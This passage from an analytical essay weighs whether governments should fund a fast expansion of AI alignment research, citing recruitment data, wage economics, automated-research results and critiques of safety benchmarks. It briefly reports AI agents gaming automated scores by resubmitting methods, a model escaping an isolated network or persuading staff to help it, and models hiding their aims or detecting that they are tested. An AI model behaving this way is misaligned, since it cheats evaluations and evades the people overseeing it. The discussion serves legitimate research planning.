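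### Proposals for much larger programmes

The best-known proposal on a larger scale came from Samuel Hammond in May 2023. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he argued that the American government should spend several billion dollars on a joint project with the leading AI companies. It would have five functions:

- make the companies disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules
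- build government data centres, with no connection to outside networks, for the most dangerous training runs
- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research and test risky models in secure facilities
- let academics and other outsiders study the insides of large models
- train models for the government's own use.

Most of the money would probably go on computing. Hammond wanted the state to train models far larger than companies could yet afford, so that researchers would see dangerous behaviour years before such models became commercial products. He also wanted experiments that deliberately train AI systems to behave badly, which he considered too risky for private groups.

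Hammond accepted the risk that the project would create the systems it was supposed to protect people from, because he thought that advanced AI was coming anyway and that it would be better to find out how it behaved under controlled conditions. His argument depends on the controls working. A disconnected network makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent a spy from stealing the model or the model from persuading a staff member to help it.

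Hammond's plan would also employ many more alignment researchers. He described part of it as a jobs programme for interpretability research. He thought the field needed a lot of labour and that too few researchers had access to large models. He gave no headcount, but a tenth of a $3 billion budget would pay 1,500 researchers $200,000 each for a year. AI agents can now do some of the labour he had in mind, so a similar project today might spend more on computing and less on junior staff.

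He expected existing groups such as Redwood Research to help set the research priorities or even run the project, which would probably mean doing less of their present work.

Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory with its own computing, named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. Versions of the idea differ in how much they would spend on safety and on making Europe competitive in AI. Such a laboratory could employ thousands of researchers but add very few to the alignment workforce.

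A government could also repeat the Alignment Project at ten times the size. £270 million could pay for about 900 researchers for two years and nearly double the field. But the first round attracted only about 800 applications, and the institute thought 101 of them worth developing. Funding 600 similar projects from the same pool would mean accepting three quarters of applicants instead of 7.5%. Giving each project an hour of advice a week would also require about 15 full-time experts.

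## Where additional researchers could come from

A government that wanted to double the field within a year or two would need people who already had most of the skills. The most likely candidates are machine-learning academics, scientists in a few neighbouring subjects and engineers at consulting firms. Many of these people could write useful code or prove useful theorems within months, but they would know much less about which problems matter for alignment. AI agents could also do some of the work.

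### Machine-learning academics

About 94% of the papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted in 2025 were not about AI safety, so there are plenty of researchers to recruit. They can already train models, and the professors among them have supervised doctoral students. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures could probably test within a few months whether a language model stays honest in unfamiliar conversations. She might need longer to understand why a model that passed every such test could still be untrustworthy.

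Persuading a researcher to switch topics may be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants on particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction took a lot of money. An earlier version of the abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year, or a four-fold increase in funding. The published version adds that the targeted grants may still have been good value, because they attracted scientists who were more productive.

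Getting professors to change subject could cost less in machine learning, where they can keep the same chips and much of the same code. But moving into alignment may be a much bigger change than the one whose cost Myers estimated, and machine-learning academics can earn a great deal elsewhere.

Changing fields is difficult partly because funders expect results straight away. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, knew of no grant meant just for scientists to change their laboratory's focus. A government could offer one that covers a year's salary and some computing, with no papers due at the end. This would give a professor time to read the literature and discard a few ideas that don't work.

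Researchers may also change their proposals more than their research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared health projects funded by the European Union and the National Institutes of Health with the papers they produced. Strategic funding clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers.

### Cryptographers and complexity theorists

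Complexity theorists study how much computing problems require. One of their standard questions is how a verifier with little computing power can check the claims of a much more powerful prover who may be lying. Supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors is a similar problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing proposals for supervising such systems, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, may fail because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weakness.

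A complexity theorist could start on a question like that almost immediately, with hardly any computing power, but she would be less likely to know whether her assumptions fit real models. A theorem about a prover with a fixed strategy may not be much use for a language model whose answers change when the user rephrases the question.

Cryptographers have a similar advantage, because they design systems that stay secure when some participants cheat. Britain's Alignment Project already funds a few of them, mostly to work on topics such as watermarks and backdoors. Probably few people in either field are both suitable and willing, so they would add ideas and supervisors more than large numbers of researchers.

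### Recruiting whole research groups

*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggested that funders decide what expertise they need, find people doing closely related work, and ask what it would take for them to switch, instead of waiting for applications. The post drew on the recruitment of American physicists during the Second World War, and proposed that funders offer enough money to change the focus of entire computer science groups.

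The post's main example is the work of two cryptographers, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, on "covert adversaries", who cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Researchers who study how to verify what others are doing with AI have adopted the idea, but the post's author could find no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to develop it further. This is fairly weak evidence of neglect, since funders seldom announce offers that don't lead to a grant, and this kind of verification is mostly outside alignment. Still, approaching such researchers would take little effort.

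Recruiting whole research groups could ease the shortage of supervisors. If 2,000 newcomers arrived separately and each needed two hours a week with an alignment expert, supervising them would take 4,000 hours a week, or the full working time of 100 people. If they arrived as 250 groups of eight and only the group leaders needed those two hours, the experts would spend 500 hours a week, or the full working time of about 13 people. The leaders, who already know how to supervise, would do the rest.

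This is probably too optimistic for the first year. A professor who has just changed fields can find a mistake in a student's proof but may not notice that the theorem is irrelevant to alignment, and a group of eight could waste its time as a result. The whole group also can't always switch. A student three years into a thesis on database security has good reasons to finish it, and a postdoctoral researcher who wants a job in cryptography needs to keep publishing in cryptography. A government might get the professor, two new students and some of everyone else's time.

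At Myers's price of $1 million a year, 250 group leaders would cost $250 million a year. Offering money directly to a particular professor might cost less, because she wouldn't have to spend months on a proposal that would probably fail. But public agencies usually have to justify awarding money without a competition, and somebody with good judgement would have to choose the professors.

Direct offers would also avoid the field's slow hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and three organisations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Few of the candidates were scientists. Most had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so frustrated candidates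 may be overrepresented. But a tenured professor has even less reason than these candidates to accept an eight-month hiring process.

### Engineers at consulting firms

A government can hire consultants by contract, without persuading anyone to change career. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Maximilian Schons and six co-authors searched business databases, conference papers and the web, and found 403 firms that offered machine-learning consulting, with 3.27 million employees in total. The team wanted to know how many of these employees could train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why a model was misbehaving.

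The median estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. That is about one employee in 2,900, but roughly as many people as do alignment research now. The 20 largest firms employed about 400 of them, and 76 firms with 100 to 999 employees had nearly as many.

The estimate comes from LinkedIn profiles. Three keyword filters and three language models each labelled every person as qualified or not. A statistical model then combined the labels, allowing for the chance that several filters or language models would make the same mistake. On 585 profiles that people had rated by hand, the combined method found 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the unqualified people.

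An error rate of 7.4% would produce about 240,000 false positives among 3.27 million people. The final figure is far lower because the statistical model was built on the assumption that qualified people were rare, averaging one in a thousand at the largest firms and one in ten at the smallest. The total therefore depends heavily on those assumptions. It could also be too low, because Schons and his co-authors had only keyword counts, not full profiles, for the very largest firms. When they used the same shortcut on Anthropic, they found only nine qualified people among 2,000 employees.

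The work trial is better evidence, though it covered few firms. Schons and his co-authors approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the 403. Twenty applied, and eight took part in July and August 2025. Each had three days and two full-time people to implement a method that makes a model forget selected information in stages. Two machine-learning researchers scored the results. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three earned none.

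These firms wanted the work and had passed an application process, so five successes out of eight is weak evidence about consulting firms in general. They charged $45 to $350 an hour, or $90,000 to $700,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. Small firms tended to lack spare staff. Large ones wanted contracts above a minimum size, which would be less of a problem for a government than for a charity.

The most important finding for an influx is that even highly competent firms preferred to have an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, specify the outcomes and take responsibility for the research direction. The trial supplied the method, the code to build on and the criteria for success, so a firm could score 90% without showing that it could pick a worthwhile problem.

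Consultants probably need less of a senior researcher's time than fellows do, because they can already write good code and manage their own deadlines. If one senior researcher could direct four teams of five, 1,000 consultants would need 50 senior researchers. That would be more than 40% of the 120 senior researchers at the start of the earlier growth model.

According to MATS, AI companies rely heavily on internal hiring for jobs that turn safety research into working products, because their own engineers already know the company's systems. Governments have little influence over these hires.

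### More researchers or higher pay

When skilled people are scarce, extra money can raise their pay without adding many researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, wrote total spending on researchers as

E = N × w,

where N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay. If a government increases E and N can't grow, then w must. Suppose the field has 120 senior researchers who earn $400,000 each, a total of $48 million. A government adds $20 million to hire 50 more. If nobody else is qualified, the government can only bid for the same 120 people, and once the whole $68 million has gone on salaries they earn about $567,000 each.

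In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used a national survey to compare American scientists' and engineers' wages with government research spending, and found that wages rose significantly when spending did. Much of the money went to defence, and the effect was strongest in defence-related occupations. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that the study covered 1968 to 1994, and that aeronautical and electrical engineers gained while civil and chemical engineers did not. This difference makes it less likely that a general boom in engineering explains the result.

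Romer illustrates the size of the wage effect with federal research spending, which grew by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this growth raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If spending on physicists had grown by 11%, it would have bought only about 4.5% more of their work. Goolsbee concluded that studies that ignore wage increases may overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30% to 50%. Companies without government money also had to pay more for the same staff, so they could afford less research.

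The effect probably applies to only part of the alignment workforce. Fellowships turn away most of their applicants, so a government could hire many more juniors without raising their pay. It would have to match what AI companies pay experienced machine-learning engineers, but spending a few hundred million dollars a year would hardly change that rate. Senior alignment researchers are much more like Goolsbee's physicists, because there are few of them and nobody can train more within a year.

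The comparison is also weaker because of computing costs. In the 1990s, equipment accounted for only 5% to 7% of American universities' research spending, so most of any increase was available for salaries. Alignment projects can spend a larger share of their budgets on computing. MATS, for instance, now budgets more for each fellow's computing than it offered as a stipend in summer 2026.

Higher pay may still keep a senior researcher from leaving for a job making models more capable, and over a longer period it can attract people into the field, as Goolsbee accepted. Romer doubted that American universities would respond well to higher wages for scientists, and preferred to pay for training directly. He noted that foreigners had responded faster than Americans when doctoral programmes expanded. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities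 awarded to foreigners rose from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number for US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. Easier visas might therefore help an influx as much as higher salaries would.

### AI agents

The evidence on agents changed greatly in one year. In 2025, Schons and his co-authors had a METR staff member give the consultants' task to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every run scored between 30% and 40%, too low even for a conditional recommendation. Most agents wrote the code and documented it reasonably well, but few ran the method to completion and none finished the evaluation.

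In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had much better results with Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. On each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a way of retraining a small model, and write a short paper on the method before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

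| | Consultants' task, 2025 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Implement one specified method | Find a method that reduces a known failure |
| Attempts | 8 runs for each model | Roughly 150 scored methods for each failure |
| Scoring | Code, experiments and written report | Automatic benchmarks |
| Result | 30% to 40%, no recommendation | Reduced all ten failures |

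The models had improved, but the second task also suited agents better, because they got a score after every attempt and could try again. Nobody appears to have repeated the consultants' trial with newer models. The improvements in the second study seem real, because for all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and on three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents' result was also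 the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people could refine the methods agents find.

Another result casts more doubt on the idea that newcomers need a senior researcher's direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. But people had already chosen the failures and validated the benchmarks, which is a large part of setting a direction. The choice of benchmarks mattered, because agents that worked on only one benchmark produced methods that did not generalise.

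In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, while the full training has to address many other problems.

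### Replacing juniors or overloading seniors

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. A junior researcher on $100,000 a year earns that in less than three working days. Where good benchmarks exist, a government seems to have little reason to pay hundreds of newcomers to do the same work.

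Many alignment problems have no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents' mistakes may be harder to spot than people's, partly because training rewards agents for work that looks right to human judges. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

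The same paper warns that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people. The agents in the 2026 study did propose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. This similarity did not seem to hurt their scores, but on a problem without reliable scores, they could all make the same mistake.

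Checking the work could take a lot of time. The agents in the study produced 1,601 methods, and a person who spent half an hour on each would need about 20 weeks of full-time work. The benchmarks made this unnecessary. The study also used Claude to look for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, but nobody knows how many it missed. In most of the confirmed cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

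AI agents are likely to reduce the need for people who run experiments and increase the need for people who can design good tests or tell whether a result means anything. Some machine-learning academics could do this work fairly soon, because they have spent years reviewing papers and arguing about benchmarks. Most newcomers would have to learn these skills first, and running experiments is one of the main ways to do so. A government that wanted more senior researchers in five years might therefore have to pay juniors for some work that agents could do more cheaply.

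## Whether fast growth would lower the quality of research

Critics of rapid growth often warn that it would dilute alignment research. They can mean that the average quality of the work would fall, that the total amount of good work would fall, or that good work would become harder to find. The difference matters because a government might accept a lower average in exchange for a higher total.

Suppose 120 of 600 researchers do valuable work and a government pays for 2,000 newcomers. If 100 of the newcomers also do valuable work, the share of researchers who do falls from 20% to 8.5%, but their number rises from 120 to 220. If only 20 newcomers do valuable work, and the original 120 researchers lose 30% of their time to supervising and reviewing the newcomers, the total falls to the equivalent of 104 researchers.

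| | Before | 100 useful newcomers | 20 useful newcomers, with 30% of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Valuable work, in full-time researchers | 120 | 220 | 104 |
| Share of the field | 20% | 8.5% | 4% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what it would take for the total to fall. Losing 30% of the original 120 researchers' time is equivalent to losing 36 of them, so the total rises if more than 36 newcomers (1.8%) do valuable work. Even if the original 120 gave up research altogether, 6% of the newcomers would be enough to replace them.

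The thresholds are this low partly because all valuable researchers in the example are equally productive. If the best 12 did half of the valuable work, and useful newcomers were only as productive as the other 108, still only about 3% of the newcomers (65 people) would have to be useful to make up for the lost time.

Good work gets harder to find even if there is more of it. Someone picking researchers at random would need to check an average of five to find one doing valuable work before the influx, and about 12 afterwards. Screening helps. If reviewers accepted 80% of valuable projects and 10% of the rest, 67% of accepted projects would be valuable before the influx and about 43% after it. This assumes that reviewers remain as accurate as before.

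### Wentworth's case against public money

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose work is mostly theoretical, wrote in an online discussion that he would prefer no funding to public funding, and the existing private funding to either. He argues that officials can't tell good alignment research from bad, so public money attracts projects that are alignment research only in name. In his account, the people running these projects come to outnumber everyone else in the field, and typical researchers decide which ideas catch on. Because alignment has no clear test of success to correct their mistakes, they end up controlling attention and grants.

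Wentworth expected the politician in charge of a large budget to know almost nothing about alignment, and to either divide the money for political reasons or defer to the field's recognised experts, who might be the wrong people. Private funders, by contrast, had generally understood the problem at least well enough to take it seriously before it became a mainstream concern. One critic replied that private funders seldom study the technical details either, and mostly rely on superficial signs of quality.

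Governments now also take the problem seriously, which has probably reduced any advantage private funders had. Politicians also don't have to choose the projects themselves. Britain's Alignment Project relied on expert reviewers, and the same critic pointed out that universities support much specialised research that no politician understands. The worry is more serious for a programme ten times the size, or for an agency whose alignment experts have left.

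It is easier to believe that money would attract projects with little connection to alignment, as may have happened with some of ARIA's mathematicians. Wentworth expected such projects to make up more than 90% of the field, but he was answering a question about $100 billion a year, enough to pay half a million researchers $200,000 each. At that salary, the 2,000 newcomers in the example would cost only $400 million a year, but they would still make up 77% of the field, so his argument could also apply to a much smaller programme.

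Useless projects waste money, but they harm other researchers only if they affect those researchers' work. Wentworth thinks they would, based on an argument he has made about science in general. *The median researcher problem* gives the example of a field in which most people understand statistics poorly. The best researchers may recognise that a popular result is worthless, but it still spreads because everyone else repeats it.

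Several readers doubted that typical researchers have this much influence. Heads of laboratories matter more than their staff, and a small minority of researchers probably has most of the influence in any field. Engineers often copy better engineers because the results are visibly better. One reader recalled a researcher who knew before psychology's replication crisis that the field's foundations were weak, but thought that was just how the field worked. That researcher needed better incentives rather than a better understanding of statistics. This isn't very reassuring about an influx, because a large grant programme creates its own incentives.

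The worked example also suggests that Wentworth's claim is too strong. In it, only 20% of the field did valuable work before the influx, so if typical researchers' tastes always prevailed, the field would already have been in trouble. But people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves.

But newcomers may be worse at this, and they would soon be reviewing papers. If a conference chose three reviewers at random from the enlarged field, there would be about a 14% chance that at least two came from the original 600. The organisers could use only experienced reviewers, but each would then have more than four times as many papers to read, assuming the number of papers grew in proportion to the number of researchers.

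### Fields with better tests of success

One critic pointed out that machine learning is huge, receives a lot of public money and still makes progress. The critic suggested that this is because experiments give good feedback and leading conferences reject most papers (NeurIPS accepts about a quarter). Another critic cited French mathematics. France has an unusually large number of secure, publicly funded research posts for its population, and by the critic's count it had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States.

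French mathematics is good evidence that public money needn't ruin a field that politicians don't understand. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, which lacks clear tests. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

Some alignment research does have decent feedback. The critic who mentioned machine learning gave interpretability and other experimental work as examples, and Wentworth agreed that such work can be useful. But he thought the most dangerous problems are those with poor feedback, because people can usually deal with a danger they see coming. He also thought a field that rewarded measurable progress would neglect these problems. For instance, how often a model hides its aims from researchers is harder to measure than how often it agrees with a user's wrong answer.

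The results on automated research make this objection even harder to answer. Newcomers are least likely to go wrong on problems with good benchmarks, but AI agents can already do much of that work. An influx of people would be most useful on problems without good benchmarks, where progress is hardest to judge.

A critic asked Wentworth to name one kind of research that wouldn't happen if alignment had public funding. Wentworth called this the wrong question and told a folk tale about a farmer who makes a leprechaun show him where its gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon round the tree and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Wentworth's point was that good alignment research might still happen, but funders, newcomers and other good researchers would struggle to find it.

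Wentworth's argument is therefore more convincing about finding good work than about the total. He was confident only that a large, undiscriminating programme would bring at most a tenth of the benefit calculated by simple multiplication. In the example, that calculation gives 400 additional valuable researchers (20% of 2,000). A tenth of that is 40, which would still raise the total by a third, though Wentworth thought the true effect could be smaller or even negative.

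### Faster progress in AI capabilities

Wentworth was more confident that public funding would do harm once he considered its effect on AI capabilities. Alignment research can make AI systems more useful, as RLHF did for chatbots, and some newcomers would probably leave for better-paid jobs making models more capable. Others might win alignment grants for work mainly on capabilities. A funder can't always tell in advance which of the two a project will mainly advance, as with the Alignment Project's grant for a new optimiser.

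The size of this effect is very uncertain. If 200 of the 2,000 newcomers ended up working on capabilities, they would add less than 2% to the roughly 11,000 employees of the four companies in Olson's column. That comparison could understate the effect, since many of the 11,000 aren't researchers, and one idea as useful as RLHF could matter more than 200 ordinary employees. But capabilities research already has far more people and money than alignment, so a given number of researchers would probably make a larger difference to alignment.

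### The time of experienced researchers

When the field had only about 150 technical researchers, people were already complaining that newcomers took up too much of the best researchers' time. One critic of rapid growth, who made this complaint in an online debate, also reported often hearing from leading researchers that their surroundings had become worse for research as people with less background joined. The critic saw many new research groups but almost no new research agendas, and thought that large groups tend towards conformity.

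A supporter of growth replied that more people would improve the chance of someone finding the right approach, and that newcomers spread across hundreds of organisations wouldn't get in anyone's way. The supporter also suspected that some leading researchers had simply become more pessimistic about the problem, which would make every new agenda look bad to them.

The critic relied on private conversations, but the later survey supports the criticism, since nearly all MATS mentors said that another fellow would slow their own projects. Spreading newcomers across many organisations would avoid crowding, but each organisation would still need someone to supervise them.

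Ryan Kidd defended MATS against related criticism in 2023. Critics had said that programmes like his trained more people than the field could employ, contributed to the race to build more capable AI, and filled the field with people who were naive or too willing to defer to others. Kidd thought all three concerns were real and important.

On jobs, he replied that former fellows had started three teams or organisations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. He added that those who went back to a university or a company could still do relevant work or return to the field later.

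On capabilities, he pointed out that the typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Most would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS also tried to discourage people who only wanted a career in AI, by paying much less than an industry internship and requiring applicants to know the main arguments about AI risk.

Kidd estimated that adding one typical fellow to safety work mattered as much as adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because many capabilities researchers did pointless work and safety still had plenty of easy problems. The argument depends heavily on this ratio, which is a guess and makes almost any programme look worthwhile. Even at the lower figure of five, MATS would do more good than harm if four fifths of its fellows went into capabilities.

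Kidd said MATS tried to limit deference by housing fellows from different research groups together and inviting speakers who disagreed with one another. A month into the main phase, each fellow had to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests changed. These measures are sensible, but Kidd gave no evidence of how well they worked.

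A crash programme could not easily copy much of this. In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety groups, and it was free to discourage people. A government that needed 2,000 researchers would have to advertise widely and pay competitive salaries, which would attract more people with little interest in safety. Kidd accepted that fast growth was risky, and thought slower, more careful research would be wiser if advanced AI were a long way off. But he expected it fairly soon, so he wanted as many people working in parallel as the supply of mentors and good applicants allowed.

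### New ideas in large fields

Citation records offer some evidence on whether growth makes good work harder to find. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They expected it to be harder for new ideas to catch on in large fields, for two reasons. Readers who can't keep up with the literature judge each new paper by its relation to work they already know. New ideas that arrive close together also compete for attention, so none gradually builds a following.

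The study counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the work it built on. It also measured how much the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changed from one year to the next, with a correlation of 1 meaning that the order stayed the same.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between this year's top 50 and next year's | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
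| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share with disruption scores in the top 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

Papers that reached the top 0.1% for citations typically took nine years to get there in small fields, but less than a year in the largest ones. This suggests that a good paper in the largest fields had little chance of gaining recognition slowly as people came across it in other papers' references.

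Size may not be the cause, because fields usually get bigger as they get older, and an older field may have settled on a few important papers for good reasons. Chu and Evans couldn't rule this out in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, although size still had a significant effect after they controlled for time. They also noted that the same paper had been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant.

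Later researchers have disputed what the disruption measure shows. Most of the argument concerns Park and colleagues' related finding that science as a whole has become less disruptive over time. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues attributed much of the decline to papers that databases list as having no references, often because the records are poor. Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that nearly 100 studies had documented a decline, some without using citations. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that reference lists have become several times longer, which distorts the measure. None of these criticisms affects the finding that the most-cited papers change less in large fields.

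Other studies give more direct evidence on how easily people find good work. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) reports that disruption and citations are more weakly linked in larger fields, so readers who rely on citation counts in those fields are more likely to miss original papers. But *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that, despite the rapid growth of science, new papers now receive more citations in their first two years than they used to, and fewer go uncited. Longer reference lists could explain part of that improvement.

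Researchers also seem to be repeating one another more often. *More of the same?* (2026) found that 25.2% of papers sampled from 2025 contained a passage similar to one in an earlier paper. Similar passages made up 1.3% of the average paper's text, about three times the level of 2015 to 2020. Nearly all the growth came from pairs of papers with no detected citation link, as one would expect if researchers were unaware of earlier work. But a paper can repeat a passage and still be original overall. The increase also began only in 2021, and the steady growth of science can't by itself explain such a sudden change.

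Alignment is much smaller than the fields in which Chu and Evans found the largest effects. It probably had fewer than 1,000 papers at Silva's ten conferences in 2025. On Chu and Evans's fitted figures, growth from 1,000 to 2,000 papers a year would reduce the disruptive share from 49% to about 42%. If papers increased in proportion to researchers in the worked example, from 1,000 to about 4,300, the share would fall to about 34%, but the number of disruptive papers would triple. Alignment researchers also read the wider machine-learning literature, which is already very large, so an influx would add less to their reading than these figures suggest.

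Some ideas spread quickly even in very large fields. A blog post about the 2021 study *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* gives deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as examples, and suggests that they spread because small laboratories could easily check that they worked. A training method that clearly reduced sycophancy could spread in the same way, but a new argument about why models might deceive people would spread less easily because researchers could not check it quickly.

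### Safety tests that reward capability

Easy checks help only if they measure the right thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the two rankings were identical and −100% means one was the reverse of the other.

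| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
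| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudiced guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The top five safety benchmarks therefore gave little information beyond what a test of general ability would have given. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so at that time developers couldn't expect to fix it just by making models more capable.

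Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. A newcomer who had to show results to a funder could do this unintentionally, for example by making a model more knowledgeable and reporting its higher score on TruthfulQA as an advance in honesty. But a benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If a researcher compares two equally capable versions of the same model, a difference in their scores may well be a difference in safety.

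The results also don't show that newcomers are particularly to blame. Experienced researchers working on scalable oversight had chosen two of the benchmarks at the top of the table. Ren and colleagues noted that this field was popular with specialists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and had attracted little interest from other AI researchers.

The models in that study are now old, and later work suggests the problem is less uniform. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks meant to test the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

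Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a cruder flaw in R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The benchmark's main score, called F1, gives a model that always answers "unsafe" a result of

2p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of records that really are unsafe. With p at 52.7%, that model would score 0.690 without reading anything, and would beat five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested. The link with capability also depended on the choice of score. The models' results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.71 with one R-Judge score but only 0.16 with another.

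Small samples can mislead as well. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off, but this was across only seven models, and the correlation was 0.02 across 18. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, so their results are probably less sensitive to which models were included, but the exact correlations could still be quite different for today's models.

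Capability and safety seem to be partly separate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general capability improvements would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2 but may be less safe, because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't.

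Many of these benchmarks concern bias, misuse or general helpfulness, and alignment researchers often build their own tests. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a funder could misjudge results than of the current quality of alignment research. An agency assessing 2,000 new researchers would be tempted to rely on benchmark scores because reading the work would take too long. It could at least ask the makers of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with general capability, as Ren and colleagues advise.

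## What happened when other fields grew suddenly on public money

Nobody can yet observe a government-backed influx into alignment research, but governments have paid for sudden growth in other fields. In wartime physics and in research on COVID-19, the best results came from experienced scientists working on problems with a clear test of success. After the United States doubled its biomedical research budget, economists found no clear sign that scientific output had risen, and many young scientists ended up competing for too few grants. Terrorism research stayed weak for years after a rush of money and newcomers in 2001, although its methods later improved.

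### Physics in the Second World War

The United States probably had only a few thousand physics researchers in 1940, but many of them already ran laboratories or trained students. Some of the best were refugees, whom the Nazis had driven out along with the mathematicians in Waldinger's study.

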